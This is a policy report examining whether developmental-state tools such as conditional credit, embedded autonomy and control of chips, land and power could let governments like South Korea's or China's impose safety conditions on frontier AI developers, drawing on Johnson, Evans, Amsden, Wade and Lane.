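# Developmental states and frontier AI: can governments that build fast also impose safety conditions?

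## What developmental states are, and who builds frontier AI

A developmental state is one that makes industrial growth its main goal and directs credit, land, licences and information towards chosen industries. Scholars first used the term for Japan and then for South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, whose governments helped turn poor economies into industrial ones within a few decades. Several governments in this tradition now want artificial intelligence industries of their own and are pursuing them with familiar tools, such as subsidised computing and fast permits.

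A government might use the same tools to set terms. An agency that helps a company build a data centre could, in exchange, require it to test its AI models for dangerous abilities, report accidents or delay a release. In this report, a safety condition is any requirement a developer must meet to train a model, release it or keep state support for it. Whether developmental states could enforce such conditions depends on how these states work and what AI developers need from them.

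### Johnson's account of Japan

The concept of the developmental state comes from the American political scientist Chalmers Johnson. His *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982) traces Japanese industrial policy from 1925 to 1975 and puts the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) at the centre of it. Johnson argued that neither the speed nor the form of Japan's growth makes sense without MITI.

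Johnson observed that every state intervenes in its economy, if only to equip an army or protect consumers, but that states differ in how and why they do it. In the countries that industrialised first, private firms built the industries, and governments began to police competition late in the nineteenth century. Johnson called this orientation "market-rational". In countries that industrialised later, the state led the drive to industrialise, an orientation he called "plan-rational". He illustrated the difference with antitrust law. The United States had many rules about how large a firm could grow, but its government took no position on which industries the country ought to have. Japanese officials did take positions on that, and based policy on them.

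He put Soviet planning in a third category, "plan-ideological", because state ownership and central planning had become values in themselves, which the authorities maintained whether or not they worked. Japan's planners left large companies in private hands, worked through them, and judged policies by their economic results.

The planners were career officials in the economic ministries, which recruited the best graduates of the best universities, drafted virtually all legislation and controlled the national budget. The ministries also defended the rule that politicians could not appoint anyone below the minister. The legal scholar Dan Henderson, whom Johnson quotes, thought that until recently Japanese officials had been largely free from review by independent courts. This helps explain their speed, but it also left outsiders with few ways to challenge an official who chose to ignore a problem.

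A regulatory state, by contrast, governs the economy mainly through general rules, which agencies and courts apply at a distance from firms. The two kinds of state differ in emphasis. Johnson saw Japan move somewhat towards regulation in the 1970s, while the United States was trying industrial policy.

The political economist Robert Wade objected that Johnson's thesis was "not much of a theory", since it described Japan's institutions without making clear what they contrasted with. Carroll and Jarvis, who report Wade's objection in *Disembedding Autonomy*, argue more broadly that later writers separated the institutions from their history and class politics and treated them as a set of tools that any government could adopt. They also think the old picture of "Japan Inc." is largely out of date, citing Japan Post, a huge savings bank whose deposits had long financed government debt and which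 the government began to privatise in 2015. This matters for AI because the best-known successes of developmental states date from decades when officials decided who could borrow.

Other scholars still focused on institutions but studied them industry by industry. The editors' introduction to the *Roundtable on Rick Doner, Gregory Noble, and John Ravenhill* (2022) recounts how political scientists after Johnson credited growth to competent officials with some political independence and regular contact with business. The book it discusses, a study of East Asian car industries, examines whether a state's abilities fit each task. Attracting foreign assembly plants mostly takes capital and labour, while developing local suppliers that can design their own parts also takes testing, standards and technical training. Malaysia scored well on general measures of good governance for decades, but its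 car policy failed badly.

### Four countries under the label

South Korea is one of the original developmental states. In *From strategic upgrading to sovereign AI*, Buzna (2026) sees the classic features again in the country's AI strategy, which combines close coordination between state and industry with a $22.6 billion support package and a state-owned computing centre. Singapore earned the label because elite agencies planned its industries and courted foreign manufacturers, while the state kept large stakes in domestic companies. The label was later extended to China, whose government sets industrial priorities in five-year plans and steers finance towards them through state-owned banks and companies. Vietnam is discussed alongside them because its Communist Party government also makes multi-year industrial plans, owns large enterprises and recruits foreign electronics and chip firms.

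Scholars disagree about whether China and Vietnam are developmental states. The political scientist Shaun Breslin prefers to describe China's path as "devolved state-led experimentation", and sceptics about Vietnam doubt that its central ministries can discipline provinces and state-owned firms.

### Frontier AI, training compute and open weights

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising a contract and answering a question about chemistry. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models. Newer models can overtake a frontier model within months.

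A model consists largely of parameters, also called weights: numbers that the developer adjusts during training, while the model works through vast amounts of text and other data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for a model that uses all its parameters at every step is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

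where a token is a fragment of a word. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That lies just above 10^26, the threshold that lawmakers in several jurisdictions have chosen for their strictest duties. For a sense of scale, Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* puts the cost of a model trained with 10^23 FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. At the same price per operation, a model at the legal threshold would cost a thousand times as much.

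Lawmakers like this measure partly because outsiders can estimate it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Analysts can still work out a rough figure from what hardware a developer used and how heavily. Compute is an imperfect guide to ability, though. The report gives the example of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several benchmarks, largely because its developers selected better training data. A compute threshold would miss a small model like this even if it were dangerous.

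An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A current example is *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and is available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The parameters take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, and 1.4 terabytes even when heavily compressed to half a byte each, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. But a company or ministry with a suitable server can run the model without going through Moonshot.

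Safety conditions depend heavily on whether a developer publishes a model's weights. Developers keep many models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. This was the most common arrangement among the notable models of 2025, covering 45 of the 95 that Stanford HAI counted. A developer can change or withdraw such a model after release if the authorities insist. No one can recall the copies of an open-weight model, so a condition on what the model itself can do has to take effect before the developer publishes the weights.

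### Where the frontier developers are

Almost all frontier developers are in the United States or China. Stanford HAI counts "notable" models, a broader group than frontier models that also includes historically important and highly cited ones. Of those released in 2025, it attributes 50 to the United States, 30 to China, five to South Korea, and one each to Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and China's Alibaba (11) released the most. Dror Poleg charts training compute instead and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

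AI hardware is spread very unevenly between the United States and China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from a research group that tracks AI's inputs, uses customs and production data to place 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States. About 10% went to China, including the chips it makes itself.

Chinese developers have nonetheless stayed close, and they lead in open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, at a level first reached by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

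These figures depend on the date and the skill measured. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the average lag for the first months of 2026 is four months, while an October estimate for cybersecurity skills is six to seven months. On any of these measures, an ability that appears first in a closed American model is likely to be available for download within a year.

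Of the four countries, only China has developers at or near the frontier under its own jurisdiction. South Korea has serious developers, but they are some way behind the frontier. One of them, LG AI Research, released four notable models in 2025 and is part of a chaebol, a large family-controlled business group. Singapore and Vietnam deal mostly with models that foreign companies have trained.

### What a state can supply or withhold

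Training a frontier model requires physical inputs that are scarce and slow to produce, starting with chips. Nvidia's chips account for more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes virtually every leading AI chip. These chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron.

The chips also need electricity. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, close to New York state's peak demand. To get that figure, analysts added up the rated power of the chips sold and multiplied by about 2.5 to cover cooling, networking and other overhead. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports the International Energy Agency's finding that power production and distribution are barely keeping up.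 In *AI is going to run out of power*, Horton (2026), who worked on energy policy in the British government for eight years, cites a projection of 50 gigawatts for American AI data centres alone by 2030 and stresses how hard it is to build energy infrastructure at short notice.

Finally, the chips have to be housed in a building, on land with planning permission and a grid connection, and often a company other than the developer does this. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A government can therefore influence a developer through the company that houses its chips.

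Governments influence each of these inputs. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) sort the instruments in national AI policies by type. For example, a state can fund an activity, restrict it through licences and controls, or make it easier through permits and priority access to the grid. Developers' dependence on these inputs gives governments influence over them. A developer that has planned a training run around a particular site loses months if the power does not arrive, and it still needs chips and electricity after releasing the model to answer users' requests. An official who can speed up or delay the grid connection therefore has bargaining power.

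A government's influence over a developer depends on what else the developer could do. Liu and Turobov distinguish the activities of firms headquartered in a country from activities on its soil, and stress that neither link amounts to government control. By their count, Vietnam's own firms hold one position in the AI supply chain, while its territory hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. A foreign company that owns such a plant is run from abroad and can make its next investment in another country.

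American export controls have made computing power scarcer for Chinese developers without cutting them off. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that official exports of Nvidia's H20 chip paused after Washington tightened its rules, and that Huawei then overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper specifications. Huawei could not fill the gap, and Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Smugglers filled part of it. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total.

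### The argument in four premises

The argument that developmental states would succeed in imposing safety conditions starts from their record with industry. If officials could make a shipbuilder produce what they wanted, they should be able to make an AI developer run the tests they want. The full argument has four premises.

1. **Officials know the firms well without being captured by them.** They deal with managers and engineers often enough to judge what a company can do and what it is leaving out. They still avoid capture, the condition of an agency that serves the firms it should supervise. The sociologist Peter Evans called this combination "embedded autonomy".
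2. **Officials control things that firms need, and withdraw them from firms that fail.** State help comes as conditional support: a firm that misses a set standard loses its credit, chips or contracts. The economist Alice Amsden's account of South Korea's industrialisation is the usual model.
3. **An ability to enforce output targets carries over to preventing harm.** An agency that can hold a company to an export quota or a construction deadline can also hold it to a safety test or a delayed release.
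4. **Firms believe that officials will enforce safety conditions even at a cost to growth.** A developer expects inspectors to check, and expects to lose support if it fails, including when the penalty would set back a national champion or a prestigious launch.

If all four hold, the abilities that let a government build an AI industry quickly also let it impose credible safety conditions on the companies in that industry.

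## Embedded autonomy

Under premise 1, officials understand the companies they supervise and can still refuse them. Doing both is hard because the people who know most about a company are those who run it, and they want the officials' help. In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), Peter Evans argued that the most successful developmental states managed both. He drew heavily on interviews with officials and executives in Brazil, India and South Korea, whose governments were trying to create computer industries in the 1970s and 1980s.

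### Cohesion inside, ties outside

Evans used "autonomy" to describe how a ministry works internally. An autonomous ministry hires on merit, usually through a competitive examination, and offers careers long and rewarding enough that an official gains more from promotion than from selling favours. Over time its officials develop shared loyalties and goals, which Evans called corporate coherence, and the ministry can then set its own aims and hold its staff to them. He took this half of the theory from the German sociologist Max Weber, who had argued early in the twentieth century that capitalism needs bureaucracies of this kind.

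Evans disagreed with Weber that officials should keep their distance from society. He defined embeddedness as a concrete set of ties between the state and particular social groups that share a project with it, including standing channels for negotiating and renegotiating policy. In Japan, officials and executives met in "deliberation councils" to gather data and work out policy. By one estimate, the deputy directors of MITI's industry bureaus could spend most of their time with senior people in companies. Evans called a state developmental only if it had both "coherent internal organization and close links to society", in the words of his publisher, Princeton University Press.

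Taiwan in the 1950s shows embeddedness and autonomy working together. K. Y. Yin, the official who shaped much of the island's economic policy, wanted a textile industry before local businesspeople would risk starting one. The government supplied the spinning mills with raw cotton, advanced their working capital and bought everything they made, and output tripled in three years. It then reduced the mills' protection and made export quotas depend on quality and price. Officials knew the mill owners well enough to coax them into business, but could still end an arrangement that suited the owners.

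Ties to business lead to capture when the bureaucracy lacks internal cohesion. In the 1950s, South Korea's first president, Syngman Rhee, filled only about 4% of higher entry-level posts through the civil service examination. He also relied on business donations to stay in power, and businesses expected favours in return. An AI agency with the same weaknesses might know which models were dangerous and still let companies release them.

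A cohesive ministry without ties to industry is aloof and short of information. India's elite administrative service accepted about 80 of every 12,000 candidates, but its examination favoured a general education over technical skills. Its officials had little in common with industrialists and no regular network for learning from them. They tried to control industry through licences, but the large business houses they wanted to restrain hoarded the licences, and the limits on production capacity kept those houses' competitors out.

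A state that has neither autonomy nor embeddedness preys on its citizens. Evans's example is Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko, where judges and clerks sold rulings and routine services, and long-term investment was a foolish risk.

Most governments contain both agencies that hire on merit and agencies that hire through patronage. Brazilian presidents appointed thousands of officials, but the country's national development bank hired by examination and promoted from within. Under a 1950s national plan, projects with both the bank's finance and a special working group met 102% of their targets, while those under the ordinary bureaucracy met 32%. A country may therefore be able to build one competent AI agency without reforming its whole civil service. But Brazil's competent agencies depended on the personal protection of presidents, and an agency that delays a national champion's launch would need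 more protection than a bank that makes loans.

### What the link with growth can show

Evans and Rauch (1999), in *Bureaucracy and Growth*, tested the first half of the theory on 35 developing countries. They asked 126 experts, including scholars and local officials, about the agencies most important to economic policy between 1970 and 1990. Their "Weberianness" score combined ten items, including the share of senior officials who had entered by examination, how long officials stayed, how far they could rise and how their pay compared with that of private managers. Singapore scored highest with 13.5, followed by South Korea with 13, and Kenya scored lowest with 1. The sample did not include China or Vietnam.

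Countries with higher scores grew faster. The correlation between the score and total growth in income per person over the twenty years was 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match. Since a country's starting wealth or schooling might explain the pattern, Evans and Rauch also estimated an equation that takes them into account:

growth, 1970–1990 (%) = −44.54 − 0.02 × income per person in 1965 + 15.77 × average years of schooling in 1965 + 16.05 × Weberianness score.

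If two countries were equally rich and equally schooled in 1965 but one scores a point higher, the equation predicts that its income per person will grow by about 16 percentage points more over the two decades. South Korea scored seven points more than the Philippines, which corresponds to a predicted difference of about 112 percentage points.

Much of this relationship reflects differences between regions. When Evans and Rauch added a variable for the four East Asian "tigers", the standardised effect of the score fell from 0.615 to 0.247. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they also added a variable for sub-Saharan Africa or Latin America. The experts answered in the mid-1990s, already knowing which countries had prospered, which could have biased their answers. Evans and Rauch tried to limit this bias by asking for descriptions instead of ratings. Later tests followed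 countries over time, with some records going back to 1789, and suggest that comparisons between countries greatly exaggerate the relationship. VoxEU's *Bureaucracy and development* calls it an open question whether and how an effective bureaucracy supports development.

Even a solid link with growth would leave the premise about AI largely untested, because the score covers only the autonomy half of the theory and includes no question about ties with firms. A country loses points if its senior officials move between government and private jobs, although this is one way they can learn about an industry. Pakistan and Hong Kong both scored 11, yet Hong Kong grew much faster.

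National income is also the wrong outcome for judging safety, because it rises when a factory opens even if the factory later poisons a river. The experts described economic ministries, and a cohesive one might use its strength to overrule safety inspectors. Industrial safety needs its own test, just as researchers have studied other outcomes separately. *Bureaucratic Effects*, for example, uses the same data to examine poverty reduction in 29 developing countries.

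Evans distinguished between promoting an industry and policing it. He called a state that concentrates on preventing undesirable conduct a "custodian", and one that coaxes companies into a new industry a "midwife". He used "husbandry" for helping and prodding those companies once they exist. South Korea did best in computers, largely through midwifery and husbandry, while Brazil and India were slowed by restrictive rules. Safety conditions are custodial work, but the best evidence for embedded autonomy comes from promoting industries.

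### Whether officials really had the upper hand

The political scientist David Kang doubts that South Korean officials were as independent of business as the theory implies. In *Crony Capitalism* (2002), he describes the country's political and business elites as mutual hostages. Politicians wanted donations and growth from the chaebol, which wanted the cheap credit the state controlled. Corruption was common, but each side could hurt the other badly enough to limit how much either took. Evans conceded part of this, writing that the government of Park Chung Hee, who seized power in 1961, depended on the chaebol to deliver the growth that justified its rule.

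Kang's account can explain rapid growth without assuming that officials are especially honest, but it gives less reason for optimism about safety. Mutual dependence protects the two parties only from each other, and both may profit from ignoring a hazard that falls on people outside the bargain.

Companies also became less dependent on their governments. The geographer Henry Yeung argues that East Asian firms outgrew the developmental state by joining global production networks, in which foreign customers and partners matter more to them than ministries at home. Their size alone changed the relationship. The combined sales of the ten largest chaebol were equal to 15% of South Korea's national product in the mid-1970s and 67% a decade later. (Sales include the cost of inputs, so these figures overstate the groups' share of the economy.)

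Carroll and Jarvis argue that as markets became global, business interests separated from national projects, and governments redirected their abilities towards serving those interests rather than simply growing weaker. If they are right, a ministry can remain highly capable and still lose the will to refuse a company.

Evans had expected something similar, since a state that succeeds in building up companies also makes them harder to control. Evans and Heller add in *The state and development* (2018) that the original autonomy depended on unusual conditions. War and revolution had removed the landed elites of South Korea and Taiwan as a political force, local industrialists were weak, and there was little foreign capital. Frontier AI developers are rich, and most governments that want their investment are dealing with foreign companies, so these governments start from a weaker position than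 Park did.

Some states have lost less control over business than others. Evans and Heller cite research concluding that Chinese business has come nowhere close to challenging the power of the state. Governments still influence developers' access to chips, land and electricity. Premise 1 therefore has to be checked agency by agency and company by company, because a country's reputation as a developmental state is not enough to establish it.

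A state that stays in control may create a different problem. Cheang's *Why mission-directed governance risks authoritarianism* argues from East Asia's history that a government that organises society around missions tends towards a single overriding one. Markets and democratic politics have no fixed direction, so officials must use their discretion to set one, and they may need authoritarian discipline to keep everyone to it when the future is uncertain. If the mission is to become a leading AI power, an official who recommends delaying a model looks like an obstacle to it.

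Cheang describes a risk that grows the more consistently a government pursues its mission. The later history of South Korea and Taiwan shows that this risk can recede. Both began moving towards democracy in the 1980s, and Evans and Heller report that they expanded social protection and kept inequality low during that transition. They took on these new goals while continuing to promote industry. Safety could become another such goal, but only if someone pressed for it.

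### Ties with the people at risk

Business had a near monopoly on access to officials in the classic developmental state. Officials treated industrialists as partners and as sources of information about which industrial goals were feasible. Evans and Heller describe other social groups as "peripheral if not threatening" to this partnership.

That arrangement is poorly suited to safety decisions. Suppose a ministry and a developer are discussing whether to release a model that could help criminals break into hospital networks. The ministry wants a successful industry and the developer wants revenue. The hospitals and patients who would bear the damage are absent, and neither side gains much by raising their concerns. Even an honest, well-informed ministry could agree to a reckless release.

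Evans ended his book by looking for governments with wider ties. One was the Indian state of Kerala, where income per person was about a third below the national average but infant mortality was less than half Brazil's. Kerala had a competent civil service and well-organised peasants and workers who put pressure on it. According to one researcher, if a primary health centre went unstaffed for a few days, local activists would lead a large demonstration at the nearest regional government office. Officials therefore heard about the failure quickly from the people it affected and had a reason to correct it.

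Evans's second example was Austria in the 1970s, where the government dealt regularly with organised employers and with a trade union federation that represented about 60% of the workforce. He thought having several organised groups would make it easier for a state to keep its autonomy, because no single group could dominate it, whereas the usual worry is that more access to the state leads to more capture.

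Evans and Heller also broaden the purpose of the developmental state, defining development as enhanced well-being and democracy as accountability to goals that a society works out through deliberation. A ministry cannot learn those goals by talking only to companies. For AI, ties beyond industry might mean that hospitals, electricity suppliers, unions and consumer groups sit on the panels that review a developer's safety tests and can demand reasons when an agency approves a release.

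Citizens would find this harder with AI than with an empty clinic. A person denied a bank loan may not know that a model influenced the decision, and the future victims of a cyberattack are not yet a group that can organise. Outside groups would need access to incident reports and test results, and people who can interpret them. These groups would also have their own interests. In Kerala, tenants who gained land through reform later opposed further redistribution to landless labourers. Wider participation makes it more likely that someone will raise a neglected risk, but officials still have to judge whether it is serious.

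### What only the developer knows

Much of what matters about a frontier model is invisible from outside, whereas a textile official could walk through a mill, count the machines and inspect the cloth. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they release it, so an ordinary user cannot easily tell what it could do without that training. Developers may also keep unfavourable test results, accidents and entire models secret.

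| What an agency needs to know | How it can find out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangerous abilities the model has without its safeguards | Test a version that has no safeguards | Testers may miss an ability because they lack the time or the right method |
| What the developer's own tests found | Demand complete records, including abandoned tests | The developer chooses what to test and write down |
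| What went wrong during training and internal use | Require incident reports, inspect logs and protect staff who come forward | Staff may stay silent for fear of losing their jobs |
| Whether thieves could steal the weights | Inspect the site and hire specialists to attempt a break-in | The findings go out of date when the company changes its systems |
| Which stronger models are on the way | Require notice of large training runs and check it against chip and electricity use | A model can improve without another large run |

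Open-weight models only partly close this gap. An agency can test one without the company's permission, but only once it is too late to stop the release. The weights also do not come with a record of the developer's tests or accidents. For both reasons, officials want earlier access, and bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test some models before public release.

The terms of that access affect an agency's independence. If a company grants access voluntarily, it can withdraw it, so officials may soften their criticism to stay on good terms. The agency then loses some autonomy, even without bribery. A legal right to test models and inspect records would reduce this pressure, though officials would still need cooperative engineers to explain what they were looking at.

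Supervising several developers also helps. If four companies report security incidents and a fifth reports none, officials know to question the fifth. An agency with a single national champion has nothing to compare it with and may accept the company's habits as normal. Evans saw a similar danger in South Korea, where the state had concentrated its ties on a few very large firms and never fully escaped the risk that officials would serve the interests of individual companies.

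### Hiring from the companies

Few civil services train people who can evaluate a frontier model, so an AI agency will probably have to hire some of its staff from developers. South Korea has recruited even senior officials from AI companies. A former engineer knows which records a company is likely to keep and which excuses for a missing test are plausible. Without such people, an agency may not understand what it finds, even if it has the right to inspect everything.

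The same engineer may still own shares in a former employer or hope to return there, and could lose money or a future job by delaying a model. Even without a personal stake, an official who has spent years at AI companies may share the industry's view of which dangers are serious and consider its usual tests sufficient. This form of capture is familiar from nuclear regulation.

The lifelong careers Evans describes would reduce officials' temptation to please a future employer, but they are poorly suited to a technology that changes within months. Japanese officials often took company jobs when they retired early, a practice known as *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". A committee inside the ministry assigned these jobs, so officials did not choose their own. This worked for early retirees, but AI specialists are more likely to enter government in mid-career and leave after a few years,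 and no ministry committee controls where they go next.

Low pay makes it harder to keep evaluators. In the early 1990s, the World Bank estimated that Singapore's officials earned 110% of the pay in comparable private jobs. South Korea's top civil servants earned less than half as much as senior managers at big private companies in 1986. An AI agency that pays that much less than developers do will train evaluators and then lose them to the companies they were supervising.

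An agency can require new staff to sell their shares, bar them from decisions about former employers and impose a waiting period before they return to the industry. A long wait offers more protection but deters good applicants unless the agency pays them for it. These rules address personal gain but do little about shared assumptions. To address those, the agency can pair former company engineers with career officials and academic researchers, and let outsiders such as hospital security staff question the team's conclusions before it approves a release.

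## State support that firms can lose

An agency that understands a developer still needs a way to make it comply. Under premise 2, that is the threat of withdrawing support. The best-known case is South Korea under Park Chung Hee. In *Asia's Next Giant*, Amsden (1989) examined about 35 Korean enterprises in industries such as textiles, cement, steel and shipbuilding. She argued that Korea, India and Turkey all deliberately distorted prices to favour industry, but that Korea's government demanded something in return for its subsidies, while India and Turkey mostly did not.

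### How Korea tied credit to exports

Park's government nationalised the commercial banks five months after the 1961 coup. The next year it began to guarantee foreign loans to companies it approved, which removed the lender's risk of default. Officials then had a say over almost all the capital a Korean firm could raise, apart from an unofficial "curb" market.

Approved credit was extremely cheap. Amsden calculated what a foreign loan really cost a Korean firm:

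real cost = foreign interest rate + yearly fall in the won − Korean inflation.

For 1971–1975 this gives 7.9 + 7.8 − 18.7 = −3.0% a year, so a borrower paid back less in purchasing power than it had received. Domestic banks charged an average of 17% before adjusting for inflation, and the curb market charged 40%. A firm that lost the government's support could therefore face a ruinous rise in its borrowing costs.

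In return, the government expected firms to export. Nearly every firm that regularly received long-term subsidised credit had to sell abroad, although some new industries, such as cars, got more time. Officials set export targets for individual firms and constantly pressed managers to meet them. In a survey of 105 exporters, 53% of the answers about 1976 described harmful effects of the targets, such as price cutting or sales diverted from the home market, while 37% credited the targets with faster growth in production. The government made up for unprofitable exports by keeping foreign competitors out of Korea, so that exporters could charge more at home. This protection was a second benefit that officials could withdraw.

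Officials also watched what firms did with the money. They negotiated the prices of many goods every year and limited how many firms could enter an industry. Anyone who illegally moved $1 million or more out of the country faced at least ten years in prison and possibly death. Amsden thinks this deterred owners from using public subsidies to build private fortunes abroad.

The rules for general trading companies, which sold other manufacturers' goods abroad, show conditional support at its simplest. A company received low-cost finance for each dollar it exported. To keep its official title, it had to export a minimum amount, which the government raised every year. Managers knew the minimum in advance and what they would lose by missing it.

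Some owners of badly run firms lost their companies. Shinjin had a larger share of the Korean car market than Hyundai in the 1960s, but it went bankrupt in the 1970s after the oil shock and competition from Hyundai's Pony. The government, acting as its banker, transferred the business to Daewoo. The country's largest cement producer failed after it tried to perfect an old technology instead of adopting a new one, and its plants went to the Ssangyong group. In such cases the factories kept running under new owners, which made it easier for the state to punish failure.

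Amsden considered rewards more important than these punishments. A group that exported well or entered a risky industry received licences to enter more profitable industries. Most of her examples of punishment involve firms that were already bankrupt, so officials only had to refuse to rescue them. An AI agency might have to do something harder, such as taking chips away from a developer whose products are selling well.

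Officials could abuse this power too. Amsden lists the Kukje group among those the government punished, but many Koreans believed it was punished because its chairman gave too little to causes favoured by President Chun Doo Hwan in the 1980s. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1993 that the government had broken up the group unconstitutionally. A developer facing an agency with similar discretion might reasonably put winning political allies ahead of improving safety.

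### Taiwan's state firms and import controls

*Governing the Market* (Wade, 1990) describes a different arrangement in Taiwan, where the state owned large firms in industries such as steel and petrochemicals, and smaller private manufacturers bought materials from them. These state enterprises did the job that private conglomerates did in Korea (*East Asia's Challenge*, The American Prospect, 1990). Taiwan's government therefore depended less on a few powerful families than Korea's did.

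Wade also stressed Taiwan's control of imports. Officials could protect a local producer by refusing requests to import competing goods, and they could approve those requests if the producer charged too much or its quality fell short. The producer's customers had every reason to complain, and officials could compare its price with the import's. A government could similarly threaten to open public contracts to foreign models if a national AI champion's model failed a safety test.

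*Of miracles and models* describes the neoliberal view, which gives the state less credit and attributes Korea's growth to the discipline of the world market. The two accounts are partly compatible, because foreign customers judged the goods, while Korean officials pushed firms to export and decided what would happen to those that did badly abroad. An AI agency would need someone other than foreign customers to judge whether firms had met its safety conditions.

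### What the heavy industry drive achieved

Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, measured the effects of South Korea's most ambitious industrial policy, the heavy and chemical industry drive. Park launched it in January 1973 to develop steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. He was worried about defence because the United States had told its Asian allies to rely less on American troops, and South Korea had no arms industry. The government dismantled the policy after Park's assassination in 1979.

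Lane compared the targeted industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing, using a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the growth of the targeted industries since 1972 and subtracts the growth of the others over the same period. In simplified form, his equation is

ln(output of industry *i* in year *t*) = industry effect + year effect + β*ₜ* × targeted*ᵢ* + error,

where "targeted" equals 1 for an industry named in the drive's laws and 0 for any other. The industry effect removes permanent differences, such as steel mills being larger than furniture workshops, and the year effect removes booms and slumps that hit everyone. What remains, β*ₜ*, is the lead that targeted industries had gained by year *t*.

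The comparison works only if both groups would have grown alike without the policy. Their output followed similar paths from 1967 to 1972, and foreign lenders doubted that Korean heavy industry could compete. The World Bank had helped block an earlier steel mill on those grounds. Park is therefore unlikely to have just picked industries that were about to grow quickly anyway.

After 1972, the targeted industries' average lead in log output was 0.838, with a standard error of 0.176. Lane converts this into a percentage as exp(0.838 − ½ × 0.176²) − 1, meaning output grew about 128% more than in the untargeted industries. Labour productivity rose 17% more, and prices ended up about 10% lower relative to those of other industries. With broader industry categories, which let him start in 1967, the same conversion gives an output lead of about 77%. The untargeted industries did not shrink, and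 the lead lasted into the mid-1980s, after the special loans and tax breaks had ended.

These results are good evidence that the whole package worked for the industries it targeted, though Lane did not add up its costs. They provide little evidence about the effect of discipline. Subsidised "policy loans" made up half of all domestic credit and cost about five percentage points less than ordinary loans. Targeted industries also received tax breaks and exemptions from import duties. Lane's equation treats an entire industry as targeted, whether or not its firms met their export goals. The estimate could therefore be the same even if the gains came entirely from cheap capital and the threat of losing it had no effect.

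To separate the two, a researcher would need records of each firm's targets and loans, and could then compare firms that narrowly missed a target and lost credit with firms that narrowly met it. Without that evidence, the case for discipline rests mainly on Amsden's company studies and her comparison of Korea with countries that also differed from it in many other ways.

### Groups too large to punish

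Punishing the chaebol became harder as they grew. Control of credit gave the government power over borrowers, but it also exposed the banks to the borrowers' mistakes. Amsden reports that officials in the 1980s hesitated to let troubled firms go bankrupt because the commercial banks would have failed with them. In 1986 the government was reorganising 56 firms.

The groups also found other sources of money. The government loosened its rules for finance companies outside the banking system, many of which the chaebol already controlled. These companies' share of the financial system's deposits rose from 27% in 1980 to 42% at the end of 1984. A new competition law did little to slow the groups' expansion. The authorities approved all but two of 1,172 applications to merge.

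Daewoo shows how badly this could end. Kim Woo-choong founded the company in 1967 to export textiles, and it grew partly by taking over failed businesses such as Shinjin's. After the Asian financial crisis reached Korea in 1997, the government told the largest groups to cut their debts to at most twice their equity by the end of 1999. Daewoo instead took over another carmaker, SsangYong Motor, and kept borrowing, selling large amounts of bonds and short-term notes to investors who assumed no government would let such a big group fail.

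In the second half of 1998, regulators limited how much debt from any single business group financial institutions could hold, and Daewoo began to run out of new funding. By the summer of 1999 it could not pay its debts, and in August its creditors took charge of twelve of its companies. Prosecutors later accused its executives of inflating the accounts by about 41 trillion won (more than $30 billion at the time). The state spent heavily to protect banks and investors. In 2006, a court sentenced Daewoo's founder, Kim Woo-choong, to prison.

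The government did let Daewoo's owner lose his group, so it had not entirely given up discipline. But the threat of losing the group had not restrained him in time, because he and his lenders expected a rescue. Something similar could happen with AI if state banks, pension funds and power companies have all invested in one developer. A ministry that cut off the developer's chips would also hurt those investors, and the developer would know it.

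Daewoo also exposed a weakness in the government's measure. Officials judged the group by its debt-to-equity ratio, which they took from accounts Daewoo had prepared itself.

### Why exports were easy to judge

An export sale was harder to invent. It needed a foreign customer, who had no stake in Korea's industrial plans and could buy from Japan instead. The goods passed through customs, and the payment arrived in foreign currency through state-controlled banks. A firm could still exaggerate a shipment's value, but it had to make several records match.

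Park chaired monthly meetings on exports, so officials could spot a shortfall and press a manager about it within weeks. Because export earnings were all measured in dollars, officials could also compare a wig maker with a steel producer without understanding either industry in detail.

Exports had another advantage as a target because the government badly wanted foreign currency. A manager who gamed his quota by cutting prices or shipping goods at a loss hurt his firm, but the country still earned dollars from the sales.

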